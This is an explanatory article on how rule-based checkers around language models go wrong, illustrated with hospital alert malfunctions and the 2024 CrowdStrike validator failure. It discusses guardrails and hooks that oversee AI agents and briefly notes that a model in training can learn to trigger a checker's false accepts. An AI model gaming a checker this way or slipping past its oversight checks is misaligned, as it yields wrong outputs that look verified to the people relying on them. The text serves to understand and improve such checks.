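# When hand-written checks on language models are themselves wrong

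## What a checker around a language model does and how it can be wrong

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. Its replies vary from one run to the next, and some of them are wrong, so companies that use a model often add checkers. A checker is a program that accepts, rejects or flags an output according to fixed rules, and it always gives the same verdict on the same input. Examples include a filter for forbidden words and a set of tests that code must pass before anyone uses it. All the checkers between a model and the people or systems that use its output form the verification layer. A system that combines a neural network, such as a language model, with explicit rules or logic is called a neurosymbolic system.

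### Where checkers sit

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes five places to put a check. Input checks run on the user's message before it reaches the model, and output checks run on the reply before it reaches the user. These two are the most common. Between them, retrieval checks filter the documents the system looks up to help the model answer, dialog checks keep the conversation on a permitted course, and execution checks examine the model's calls to outside tools.

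Checks on tools matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, such as one that issues a refund or deletes a file. The timing of a check limits what it can do. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can attach their own commands, or "hooks", to fixed moments in the agent's work. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, but Anthropic warns in its guide to hooks that one that runs afterwards cannot undo what the tool has already done.

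Other checkers are used in training and evaluation, where users don't see them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to one question, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded kind of answer more likely. In evaluation, developers give the model a fixed list of tasks and a checker scores the results. A faulty checker rewards the wrong behaviour in training or produces a wrong score that people then quote in evaluation, but it doesn't send a bad answer directly to a customer.

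### Why builders want fixed rules

In many systems, a second language model does much of this work. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* shows blocklists, length limits and text-pattern filters running beside classifiers that are themselves language models, on the grounds that no single safeguard is likely to be enough. Model judges handle unexpected wording better than code does, but they cost more and can give different verdicts on the same text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code checks as fast, cheap, reproducible and easy to debug, with the main weakness that they reject valid answers in a form their author did not expect.

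*VEPA* (2026), which proposes a way of updating rules for agents, calls for decisions taken before an irreversible action to be "inspectable, reproducible, and deterministic". Being inspectable matters as much as the other two, because anyone who can read the rule can find out why it blocked a refund, argue about it and change it. An agent will also find it hard to talk its way past a fixed rule. In the tool-checking system described in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), an agent cannot meet a rule about customer consent by asserting that the customer agreed, because the checker takes the confirmation from a trusted record and ignores the agent's account.

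Reproducible does not mean right, of course. A wrong rule gives the same wrong verdict every time.

### Six kinds of checker

The simplest kind of checker is the pattern filter, which looks for certain strings of text. For example, the blocklist in Google Cloud's agent software can match listed terms as whole words, at any mention, or through a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. A rule over structured fields checks named values instead of running text. One of Anthropic's sample evaluations, for instance, requires the amount in a refund call to be no more than 100.

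An answer checker compares the model's answer with a reference answer, the stored answer that counts as correct. It finds the final answer in the reply, puts it into a standard form, and then tests whether the two are equal. In the standard example of an error, given by Gupta and Joshi, a program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are the same number.

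A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected result. For example, if a model has to fix a login page that lets people in without a password, a test submits an empty password and passes only if the page rejects it.

A logical policy is a set of if-then rules over variables. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of a rule that employees are eligible for parental leave if they are full-time and have worked for more than 12 months. Suppose someone writes that they are full-time and have worked for 18 months, and the model replies that they can take leave. The system turns the exchange into three values (full-time: true; months: 18; eligible: true). A solver, a program that works out which statements can be true together, then confirms that the claim follows from the rule.

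The strictest kind of checker verifies formal proofs. For example, a model asked to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even writes the theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The proof kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects formal proofs, then tests every step and rejects the proof if a step is missing, even if the argument is plausible.

### Ways a checker goes wrong

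The examples in this table all concern an invented online shop that uses a model to answer customers and issue refunds.

| Fault | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale fact | A fact, code or threshold in the rule was true when someone wrote it and no longer is | The shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 in March; the rule still contains 30 |
| Brittle pattern | A text-matching rule misses the same content in another form, or matches harmless content | A filter for card numbers looks for 16 digits in a row, so it misses a number typed with spaces and blocks a 16-digit parcel code |
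| Specification error | The program applies the rule faithfully, but the rule does not express what its author meant | Refunds over €100 need a manager's approval; the rule tests each payment, so €180 goes out as two payments of €90 |
| Translation error | Someone or something made a mistake in turning ordinary language into the variables or formulas that the checker reads | A customer writes "two weeks ago" and the system records 2 days since purchase |
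| Coverage gap | Something matters, but no rule or variable represents it | The shop does not take back opened cosmetics, and no variable records whether the box is open |
| Bug in the checker's own code | The rule is right and the program that applies it is not | The program reads the date 03/04 as 4 March; the customer bought the item on 3 April |
| Rule that no longer runs | The rule is still in the file, but nothing triggers it | An update renames the field "refund" to "repayment", and the rule applies only to "refund" |

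A rule can be correct when written and become wrong when a fact it relies on goes out of date. After the shop changed its terms from 30 days to 14, the old rule started passing answers that promised 30 days and rejecting those that correctly gave 14.

Specification errors are harder to see, because the program does exactly what the text of the rule requires. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a case from their work on turning written policies into rules. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that log the user in. A human clerk would understand that the clause doesn't apply to logging in. Formal proof has the same limit. A kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a valid proof passes even if that statement leaves out half of the original problem.

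Translation errors can arise whenever a checker needs variables but its input is ordinary text. In AWS's product, language models translate the text into logic, which can introduce mistakes, and a solver then reasons about the translation. The solver's reasoning is sound only for the translation it receives. Coverage gaps can arise at the same step. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the checker may find the claim valid.

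### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

A checker makes a false accept when it passes a wrong output, and a false reject when it refuses or flags a correct one. The more familiar term "false positive" is best avoided because different fields use it for opposite errors. Gupta and Joshi, who write about training, use it for a wrong answer that the checker rewarded, while people who run spam filters use it for a harmless message that the filter caught.

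A checker's false accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false reject rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false accept rate this way for checkers used in training.

People tend to notice false rejects because somebody complains, such as a customer who cannot get a refund or a programmer whose correct code is blocked. A false accept marks a wrong answer as approved. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the system then reports success and "nothing complains".

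A silent failure is a fault that produces no error message and looks the same as normal operation. Claude Code's hooks can easily fail this way. When a hook runs and detects no problem, the user usually sees nothing. Hooks match tool names case-sensitively, so a hook set up for "bash" never runs if the tool's name is "Bash", and the user sees nothing then either.

A related case is the vacuous pass, where a rule counts as satisfied only because its condition was never triggered. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example of a hardware rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. A system that never makes a request satisfies this rule. Many vacuous passes are harmless, as when a rule about refunds over €100 passes an answer to a question about opening hours. They become a problem when someone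 counts the pass as evidence that the answer is good, or when the thing to be checked is missing. For example, a rule that every legal case cited in a document must exist will pass an empty document.

Sometimes a checker cannot reach a verdict because a record is missing or its code has crashed. If it then lets the output through, it fails open; if it holds the output back, it fails closed. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as a design flaw and attributes it to builders wanting to keep the product working and save on support. The least of its effects, according to the entry, is "a false sense of security". When a hook crashes, Claude Code shows an error notice and lets most actions proceed, unless the user has set that hook to block on failure.

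A check meant to fail closed can still permit an action when data is missing. Suppose a rule permits a payment if the recipient is not on a fraud list. If the list fails to load and the program treats "no data" as "not on the list", the program permits the payment. Sankar and colleagues therefore keep an error separate from the answer "false", and their system admits an action only if every relevant part of the rule evaluates without error. For a similar reason, Bhardwaj and colleagues use three verdicts: pass, reject, and a third for when the checker could not evaluate the work. They restrict the third to faults on the checker's side, such as a missing reference file, and reject work that is empty.

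### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 500 of them are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right answers | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The checker flags 590 answers, about a third of them needlessly. Of the 9,410 it passes, 100 (1.06%) are wrong, compared with 5% without the checker. Even with a false accept rate of 20% (100 of the 500 wrong answers), about 99% of the answers users see are right.

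That 1.06% depends on the model as well as on the checker. Write p for the share of answers that are wrong before checking, a for the false accept rate and r for the false reject rate. The share of wrong answers among those that pass is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

With p = 0.05, a = 0.2 and r = 0.02, 1.06% of the answers that pass are wrong. If the questions get harder and the model is wrong 20% of the time, that share rises to 4.9%, even though a and r are unchanged.

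If the checker stops running and fails open, all 10,000 answers pass, including the 500 wrong ones. Users then receive five times as many wrong answers as before, each apparently checked. The answers look no different, so the only sign of the failure is that the number of flags falls from 590 to zero, which people will see only if they are counting flags. If the checker failed closed instead, it would hold back all 10,000 answers, 9,500 of them right, and users would start complaining within the hour.

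An imperfect checker can still be useful. The one in the example removes four-fifths of the errors, though it also wrongly flags 190 right answers. If a person needs two minutes to review an answer, the flagged ones take about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for the full 10,000. An imperfect checker can be useful in training too. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures its value as the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, here 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. Errors mostly slow learning down while that number is above zero, but at zero or below, more computing power does not help. Gupta and Joshi add an important exception for false accepts that the model can learn to trigger, because training then strengthens the behaviour that gets wrong answers accepted.

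*Rate or Fate?* advises developers to measure or estimate this number early, and the advice also applies outside training. A shop that knows its checker misses one wrong answer in five can send large refunds to a person and accept the risk on small ones. If the shop has never measured its checker, or hasn't measured it since the return period changed, it can't tell whether 1% or 5% of its approved answers are wrong.

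## Hospital alerts that stopped firing without notice

The best-documented cases of hand-written rules going wrong in everyday use come from hospitals, though none involves a language model. Many hospitals add rules to their electronic health records that warn a doctor or nurse when a treatment looks unsafe or a test is overdue. These rules are part of a clinical decision support system. The software logs every alert it shows, so researchers can work out, sometimes years later, when a rule stopped working.

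### What an alert depends on

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a typical rule of this kind. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid gland, so the hospital wanted patients who took it to have a thyroid test every year. If a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year with no thyroid test in the past year, the rule "fired", meaning that an alert suggested the test.

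The rule identifies the drug by a code number and works only while that number matches the one in the patient's record. The people who write the rules often don't control the codes. Wright, Ai and colleagues explain in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that the pharmacy often manages the list of drug codes and the laboratory the list of test codes. If the pharmacy gives a drug a new code, the rule no longer matches patients who take it, and the alert stops. If the laboratory gives the test a new code, the alert keeps firing for patients who have just had the test. A rule that checks a language model's refunds against a shop's order database also depends on codes that other people control.

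A missing alert is a false accept, because the rule has passed a record that needed attention. An unnecessary alert is a false reject. (Medical papers usually call them false negatives and false positives.)

### Four faults at one hospital

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced four faults in the system the Boston hospital had developed itself.

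In November 2009 the code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule that used it. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The rule missed only patients who started the drug after the change, and because it applies only after a year of treatment, the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as some patients came off the drug and others started it under the new code. In February 2013 one of the researchers was demonstrating the system and happened to choose this alert as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it, and the hospital corrected the rule the next day.

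The team then plotted the daily firings of all 201 active alerts and checked the graphs for anything odd. An alert reminding doctors to order a blood lead test for 2-year-olds stood out immediately because it had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the matching alerts for children aged 1, 3 and 4 had kept firing normally.

The cause was hard to establish. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a change log, but the log had no entry for this rule after 2006. An automatic audit log suggested that someone had edited the rule around the right times, but a bug in the logging software hid the order and dates of the edits. The team had old backup tapes restored and compared versions of the rule. Someone had added two conditions, one on the patient's gender and one on smoking status, without filling in which values should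 match. The software treated these unfinished conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Someone later removed them, also without leaving a note. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake, in which case anyone who tested the edit would have tested the other rule.

The third fault was a bug in the checker's own code. During a software upgrade, programmers tidied the reminder code and added a command to stop variables in one routine from clashing with variables of the same name in another. They expected the reminders to work as before, but the system produced reminders for patients they did not apply to, often several times. The record of a healthy 2-month-old boy was filled with suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Many users complained immediately, and the hospital fixed the fault within a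 few days.

The fourth rule suggests an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin, which makes blood less likely to clot, for patients with coronary artery disease who are not taking one. The rule relied on an outside service to classify drugs. After a server reboot, a database problem made the service report that no drug was an antiplatelet drug, so the rule fired for every patient with the disease, including those already taking aspirin. Users complained almost at once, but the teams involved needed nearly three weeks to find the cause and fix it. The program had treated missing data as a "no", which in this case produced too many alerts to overlook. The same failure would have stopped the alerts from a rule that warned against giving a patient two antiplatelet drugs at once.

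The table gives the size of each fault. The team estimated how many alerts a working rule would have produced by fitting a linear model to the normal periods, adjusting for growth over time and for weekends.

| Alert | How long the fault lasted | Expected alerts | Actual alerts | Difference | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | November 2009 to February 2013 | 33,293 | 23,519 | 9,774 missing | A failed demonstration |
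| Lead test at age 2 | 850 days | Not given | Not given | 176,708 missing | Researchers' graphs, after the fault had ended |
| All alerts, after the upgrade | A few days | 380,835 | 1,240,017 | 859,182 extra | Users' complaints |
| Antiplatelet drug | 19 days | 24,751 | 94,343 | 69,592 extra | Users' complaints |

Both faults that suppressed alerts lasted more than two years, while both that produced extra alerts ended within three weeks. We would expect this if hospitals rely on complaints to find faults, because complaints mostly concern false rejects. Complaints also did not always reach the right people. Wright and colleagues were surprised that users often knew about faults that software developers and patient safety leaders were mostly unaware of.

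The harm to patients is much less certain than the alert counts, because the study did not measure how many children went untested or how many thyroid problems doctors caught late. One patient can account for many alerts. The lead alert, for example, appears again whenever a new user opens the child's record. Some doctors will also have ordered the test without a reminder.

### How common such faults are

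To find out whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues emailed a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 reported at least one fault, and 19 reported faults at least once a year. The two most common causes were upgrades of the record software and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 respondents. User reports had revealed faults at 24 sites, continuing tests at 9, and reviews of alert performance at 6. No respondent was totally confident that their hospital could catch every fault before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

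The sample is small, and people who had experienced a fault may have been more likely to reply, so the survey can't show what share of hospitals have the problem. On the other hand, respondents could report only the faults they knew about.

The later collection by Wright, Ai and colleagues has the same limitation but is more detailed. It covers 68 faults from 14 American sites, most of which used commercial software. Fourteen were mistakes in entering a correctly designed rule, and 11 were mistakes in the design, which correspond roughly to specification errors. New codes or terms caused 10, and defects in the record software caused another 10. Seven arose when staff moved rules between systems, such as from a test system to the live one. In 33 cases the rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Silent faults are probably more common than these figures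 suggest, because users found 37 of the 68, and users mostly report alerts they can see.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, avoided part of this problem by starting from the logs. They studied Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital that uses software from Epic, a large commercial supplier. Kassakian looked at graphs of 226 rules covering about 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one alert active for one month) and marked 21 as suspicious. The team then checked edit dates and work logs and questioned the staff responsible. They confirmed 4 as faults, dismissed 8 as false alarms and could not classify the other 9.

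Neither analysts nor users had noticed any of the four confirmed faults:

- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. Routine maintenance put the real drug in its place, and the alert fell from at least 60 firings a month to fewer than 10.
- Staff switched off an influenza vaccine alert after each season and had to remember to switch it on again. In two separate years the analyst who normally did this was on leave, and the alert stayed off all season.
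- An alert for cancer patients with no recorded height, which doctors need to calculate some chemotherapy doses, applied to one department. When the hospital closed that department's entry in the software, the alert stopped.
- Someone edited an alert about heart disease so that more drugs would suppress it. It should then have fired less often, but firings at least doubled, and nobody could explain why.

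The false alarms had ordinary explanations. *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions* (Kassakian, 2016), the thesis behind the paper, describes an alert about a shortage of the anaesthetic propofol that stopped firing because the shortage had ended. The nine unclassified cases are more worrying. Each edit to a rule in this system overwrote the previous version, so the team often could not reconstruct what had happened several years earlier. One of the nine, an alert about patients with a particular health insurer, stopped firing in September 2012. In late 2015 an analyst built a very similar alert without knowing that the old one existed.

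Kassakian and colleagues estimate from the four confirmed faults that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will find one or two faults a year. If all nine unclassified cases were faults too, the rate would be about three times as high. The estimate also leaves out faults that did not visibly change how often an alert fired.

### How a control chart works

A person can look through 200 graphs once, but hardly every week. A control chart automates the task by comparing each new count with the range expected from past counts.

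Suppose an alert fires 100 times a week on average. If the firings are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly count is about the square root of the average, or 10. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the average, at 70 and 130. A week with 64 firings falls below the lower limit, so someone should investigate.

Kassakian and colleagues also used three tests for smaller changes that persist. One flags an alert if two out of three consecutive counts are more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side (here, below 80 or above 120). Another flags it after eight counts in a row on the same side of the average, and the third after six in a row that steadily rise or fall. Eight weeks at around 90 would therefore raise a flag, even though no single week looks unusual.

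These tests also produce false alarms. When nothing is wrong, roughly 1 count in 370 falls outside the three-standard-deviation limits by chance, so a hospital that checks 200 alerts every week would get about 28 false alarms a year from that test alone.

In Oregon, 154 of the 226 rules had a history steady enough to chart. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 of these rules that Kassakian had marked by eye, along with 44 that had looked normal. The paper reports a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value (the share of flags that are right) of 29%, but both figures measure agreement with one expert's judgment of the graphs, not success at finding faults. The team confirmed faults in only three of the 62 flagged rules and did not investigate the 44 that had looked normal.

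Charts are most useful when an alert that fires often suddenly stops. At one site studied by Wright, Ai and colleagues, an outside service that advised on orders for medical scans stopped sending results for four days. Doctors saw no alerts, and nobody complained. An automatic monitor caught the fault because the rule had been firing more than 1,000 times a day and then stopped completely.

### What a control chart misses

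If a rule was wrong from its first day, a chart cannot detect the fault, because the chart only detects change and the faulty counts become the baseline. This is a serious gap, since 37 of the 68 faults in the 14-site collection were present from the start. In one, an analyst entered the wrong minimum age for a chlamydia screening alert, for example 10 instead of 16. The alert could have fired at a steady rate for years, and the hospital learned of the mistake from users.

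Rules that rarely fire are also hard to monitor this way. If an alert fires four times a week on average, the standard deviation is 2 and the lower limit is 4 − 6 = −2. No count can fall below that, so even a week with no alerts raises no flag. The lower limit is above zero only when the average is more than 9. The test for eight counts in a row would catch the silence, but only after two months. Some of the most important rules may have this problem, since a warning about a rare and dangerous drug combination should seldom fire.

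Slow drift is harder to catch than a sudden stop. If the alert that fires 100 times a week loses 1% of its firings each month, it still fires about 89 times a week after a year, well inside the limits of 70 and 130. The eight-in-a-row test would probably detect this if the average stayed fixed at 100. But patient numbers change, so a hospital has to recalculate the average from time to time, and the new average falls along with the number of firings. The amiodarone alert failed gradually like this, losing about 29% of its expected firings over the whole period.

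Other faults barely affect the count. In 14 of the 68 cases, the rule fired for the right patients but displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. A simple chart also doesn't suit seasonal rules, because their normal rate varies. Kassakian found the fault in Oregon's seasonal influenza alert only by noticing that two winters were missing from the graph.

### Keeping rules up to date

The Oregon hospital already had a notice system to tell the owners of rules about code changes, and someone had posted a notice about the closed cancer department. But the system carried more than 200 notices a month, according to Kassakian, and each analyst had to work out by hand which of them mattered. Wright and colleagues recommend software that identifies every rule affected by a code change. This would have helped with the amiodarone rule, where the link between code and rule was explicit.

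An alert can stop working when its code stays the same but the data it relies on changes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe an alert that suggests treatment for smokers who are not receiving any. It counted varenicline, a tablet that helps people stop smoking, as treatment. In 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically added it to the list of treatments for smoking, and the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray for their eyes but were receiving no treatment for smoking. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

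Hospital practice can also change while an alert's rule stays the same. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. One alert warns staff that a patient's isolation precautions do not match the patient's infection. In April 2023, staff began overriding it far more often. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Around the same time, the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. A control chart would show the jump in overrides, but the team had to interview the staff who received the alert to connect the jump with the new policy.

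Recent studies suggest that these problems persist. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight faults in one alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, most often caused by errors in designing or building the rule. The researchers identified the causes mainly from clinicians' comments and patients' records. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* points out that such failures occur even in organisations with mature oversight and advanced analytics.

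Part of the difficulty is the amount of work. Vanderbilt University Medical Center maintains 1,496 order sets, ready-made groups of orders for a particular condition or procedure, and reviewing them by hand against current evidence takes a great deal of staff time. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* (2025) explores whether language models can help. Each organisation also has to build and maintain its own rules, even when several share a source, and small practices without technical staff may end up using outdated ones, as *Vaccination Schedules Recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2025) notes.

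Language models may also make rules easier to write. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) tested several models on writing rules for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, because clinicians and developers otherwise need several rounds of discussion to settle such rules. Hospitals could then have more rules to maintain, and a rule written by a language model would still stop working if it relied on a drug code that the pharmacy later changed.

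## The CrowdStrike validator that approved a faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had a checker meant to stop such updates, but it had approved this one. The case involves no language model, but CrowdStrike later published a detailed account of how the checker came to approve the update.

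### The sensor, the content files and the validator

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, protects computers against intruders. Its sensor, a program that runs on each customer's computer, watches for suspicious activity. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. The company releases new versions of the program, and between versions it sends out content files, which contain data rather than code and describe new kinds of behaviour for the sensor to look for.

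A content file is like a stack of completed forms. The blank form is part of the sensor's code and has a fixed number of fields. To detect a new attack, a CrowdStrike engineer fills in the fields with text patterns. When something relevant happens on a customer's computer, the sensor collects a list of values describing the event, and a component called the Content Interpreter compares the values with the patterns. If a value doesn't matter, the engineer can put a wildcard in its field, which matches anything.

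New versions of the sensor had to pass automated and manual tests. CrowdStrike then ran them on its own computers and gave them to early adopters before offering them to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

Content files went through a much shorter process. A program called the Content Validator checked each file, and if the file passed, CrowdStrike sent it to all customers at once. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, told a congressional hearing that it did this 10 to 12 times a day (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

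### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor. It included a new form for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file that defined the form listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

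Until July, field 21 had always contained a wildcard, which the interpreter could match without reading the 21st value, so the mismatch had no effect.

| Date in 2024 | Test or release | Field 21 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February | 12 automated test cases during development | Wildcard | Passed |
| 5 March | Stress test on several operating systems | Pattern matching any value | Passed |
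| 5 March | First release to customers | Wildcard | Worked normally |
| 8 to 24 April | Three more releases | Wildcard | Worked normally |
| 19 July | Release of two more completed forms | Specific pattern in one of them | Crashes |

On 19 July the validator compared the new file with the definition and passed it because the file had patterns for 21 fields and the definition listed 21. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC. On customers' computers, the interpreter then tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20.

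The list held memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the interpreter read past the end of the list and treated the next number in memory as an address. The code checked whether the address was empty before using it. The number wasn't empty, so it passed the check, and the sensor tried to read from an invalid memory address.

This error would normally crash only the application in which it occurred. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart like a normal program, so the whole computer crashed. Microsoft's study of the crash reports confirmed that the sensor had read beyond the valid data.

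In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, his written statement to Congress, Meyers (2024) described the file as having "an extra input for which there was no defined action". This differs slightly from the company's technical analysis, which said that the file had the intended number of fields and the sensor supplied one value too few. CrowdStrike later corrected the sensor to supply all 21 values.

### What the outage cost

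CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. *The 21st Field* (Tokar, 2026) points out that this was how long the file was available, not how long the outage lasted, because withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. At first, someone had to restart each machine by hand and delete the file. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

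The figure of 8.5 million machines is an estimate from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which puts it at less than 1% of all Windows machines. Crash reports can't give an exact count because customers choose whether to share them and Microsoft collects only a sample.

Many of the affected machines ran essential services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell quoted the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. Some of the losses were still in dispute two years later. United Airlines sued an insurer over a $5 million share of its claim, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

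### Why the validator's approval meant so little

CrowdStrike blamed a bug in the validator in its preliminary review, and its later analysis lists "a logic error". However, the validator compared each file with the definition, as CrowdStrike had designed it to do, so this looks more like a specification error than a bug in the checker's own code. CrowdStrike needed to know whether the sensor could process the file, and a match with the definition shows this only if the definition describes the sensor accurately.

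The engineers' tool for filling in the forms took its list of fields from the same definitions file. If the definition had wrongly listed 25 fields, the tool would have offered 25 and the validator would have accepted all 25. The number of fields in the file would therefore always match the number the validator expected, whatever the sensor did.

A test result is evidence for a claim only if that result would be less likely if the claim were false. The validator would have passed the July file whether the sensor supplied 20 values or 21, so its approval was not evidence that the sensor supplied enough. The validator could still catch other mistakes, such as a file that did not match the definition.

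The online shop with the outdated 30-day return period could make the same mistake. If its model and its checker take the period from the same outdated policy file, every answer that gives the period as 30 days will pass. A second checker would not help if it used that file too.

### What the earlier successes showed

The preliminary review gives three reasons why CrowdStrike released the July file without further tests: the March stress test, earlier successful releases of the same form, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator".

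The four earlier releases ran on customers' computers, so they provided evidence that the validator could not. They showed that the sensor could process this form when field 21 held a wildcard. But they would have worked whether the sensor supplied 20 values or 21. An engineer who put the chance of a mismatch at 1% before the first release should still have put it at 1% after the fourth, and after 100 more like them.

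Microsoft's certification of the sensor had a similar gap. CrowdStrike submits each new version for certification, and the tests use the content files current at the time. When version 7.11 was certified, no content file had a specific pattern in field 21.

CrowdStrike had also used the validator for more than a decade, which at 10 files a day would be over 36,000 files. Meyers told the hearing that, to his knowledge, this problem had never appeared before. After the outage, the company checked all its other forms and found none with the wrong number of values. As far as anyone knows, then, the validator's earlier record came only from forms whose definitions matched the sensor, so CrowdStrike couldn't tell from it what would happen when one didn't match.

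Meyers said that staff had followed the company's procedures and that the fault was in the validator, where the file had "tested as clean or good".

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's most direct repair was to add a check to the software that builds the sensor. The check compares the number of fields in each definition with the number of values the code supplies. Engineers wrote it on the day of the outage and had it in use by 27 July. It would have exposed the mismatch in February, before any customer had the new version of the sensor.

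CrowdStrike also added automated tests that put a specific pattern in every field of every form, one field at a time. It now tests every new completed form. Previously, it ran its stress test on one completed form when it introduced a new type, and later forms of that type needed only the validator's approval.

As a stopgap, CrowdStrike made the validator accept only a wildcard in field 21 of this form. It then planned to add a check, due by 19 August, that would reject patterns that cover more fields than the sensor supplies.

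Finally, on 25 July engineers added a bounds check to the interpreter, which now confirms that an entry exists before reading it. The check runs on the customer's computer against the actual list, so it works even if the definition, the tests and the validator are all wrong. But if the sensor skips a rule it can't evaluate, the computer keeps running while the rule detects nothing, and the failure goes unnoticed unless the sensor reports it.

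### Staged release as a second line of defence

CrowdStrike also stopped sending content files to everyone at once. It now runs each new file on its own computers first, then releases it to early adopters and then to wider groups, or "rings". At each stage it waits and examines reports from the sensors before going further, and it withdraws the file if something is wrong. Customers can put their test machines in an early ring and their most important systems in a late one. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can keep a system on a particular version of the content.

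Staged release would very probably have caught the July fault, because it runs the real file on the real sensor and doesn't depend on the definition. Meyers told the hearing that CrowdStrike would now detect such a fault before the file left the company. Even if the internal stage had missed it, a first outside ring containing 1% of the machines that crashed would have limited the crashes to about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, provided CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file at that point.

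Releasing updates in stages was not new in 2024. Swalwell reminded the hearing that Symantec, another security company, had started doing so after a faulty update crashed customers' computers in 2007. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of the sensor. Meyers said that he did not believe treating content files as code was an industry standard, and that the company had not done so because the files held only configuration information. This seems a weak reason, since a data file that tells a program in the kernel what to read can evidently crash a computer just as new code can. Microsoft has since announced, together with security companies, that all updates to security products must be gradual and monitored.

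Rings also have limits. They reveal a fault only if something triggers it in an early ring and somebody can see the result. The March and April releases would have passed through every ring because nothing in them used the missing value. CrowdStrike lists crashes, surges in false detections and slower performance among the problems that staged release should limit, all of which are easy to see. A rule that misses the attack it was written for causes none of these problems, so it could pass through every ring and reach millions of computers, where it would be as inactive as the lead test alert in Boston.

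Staged release also delays content updates, which CrowdStrike sends often because attackers keep changing their methods. Meyers acknowledged that customers who wait for a later ring have less protection against the newest attacks. The company has since enabled its sensors to detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode, so that a person no longer has to visit every machine if a faulty update gets through.

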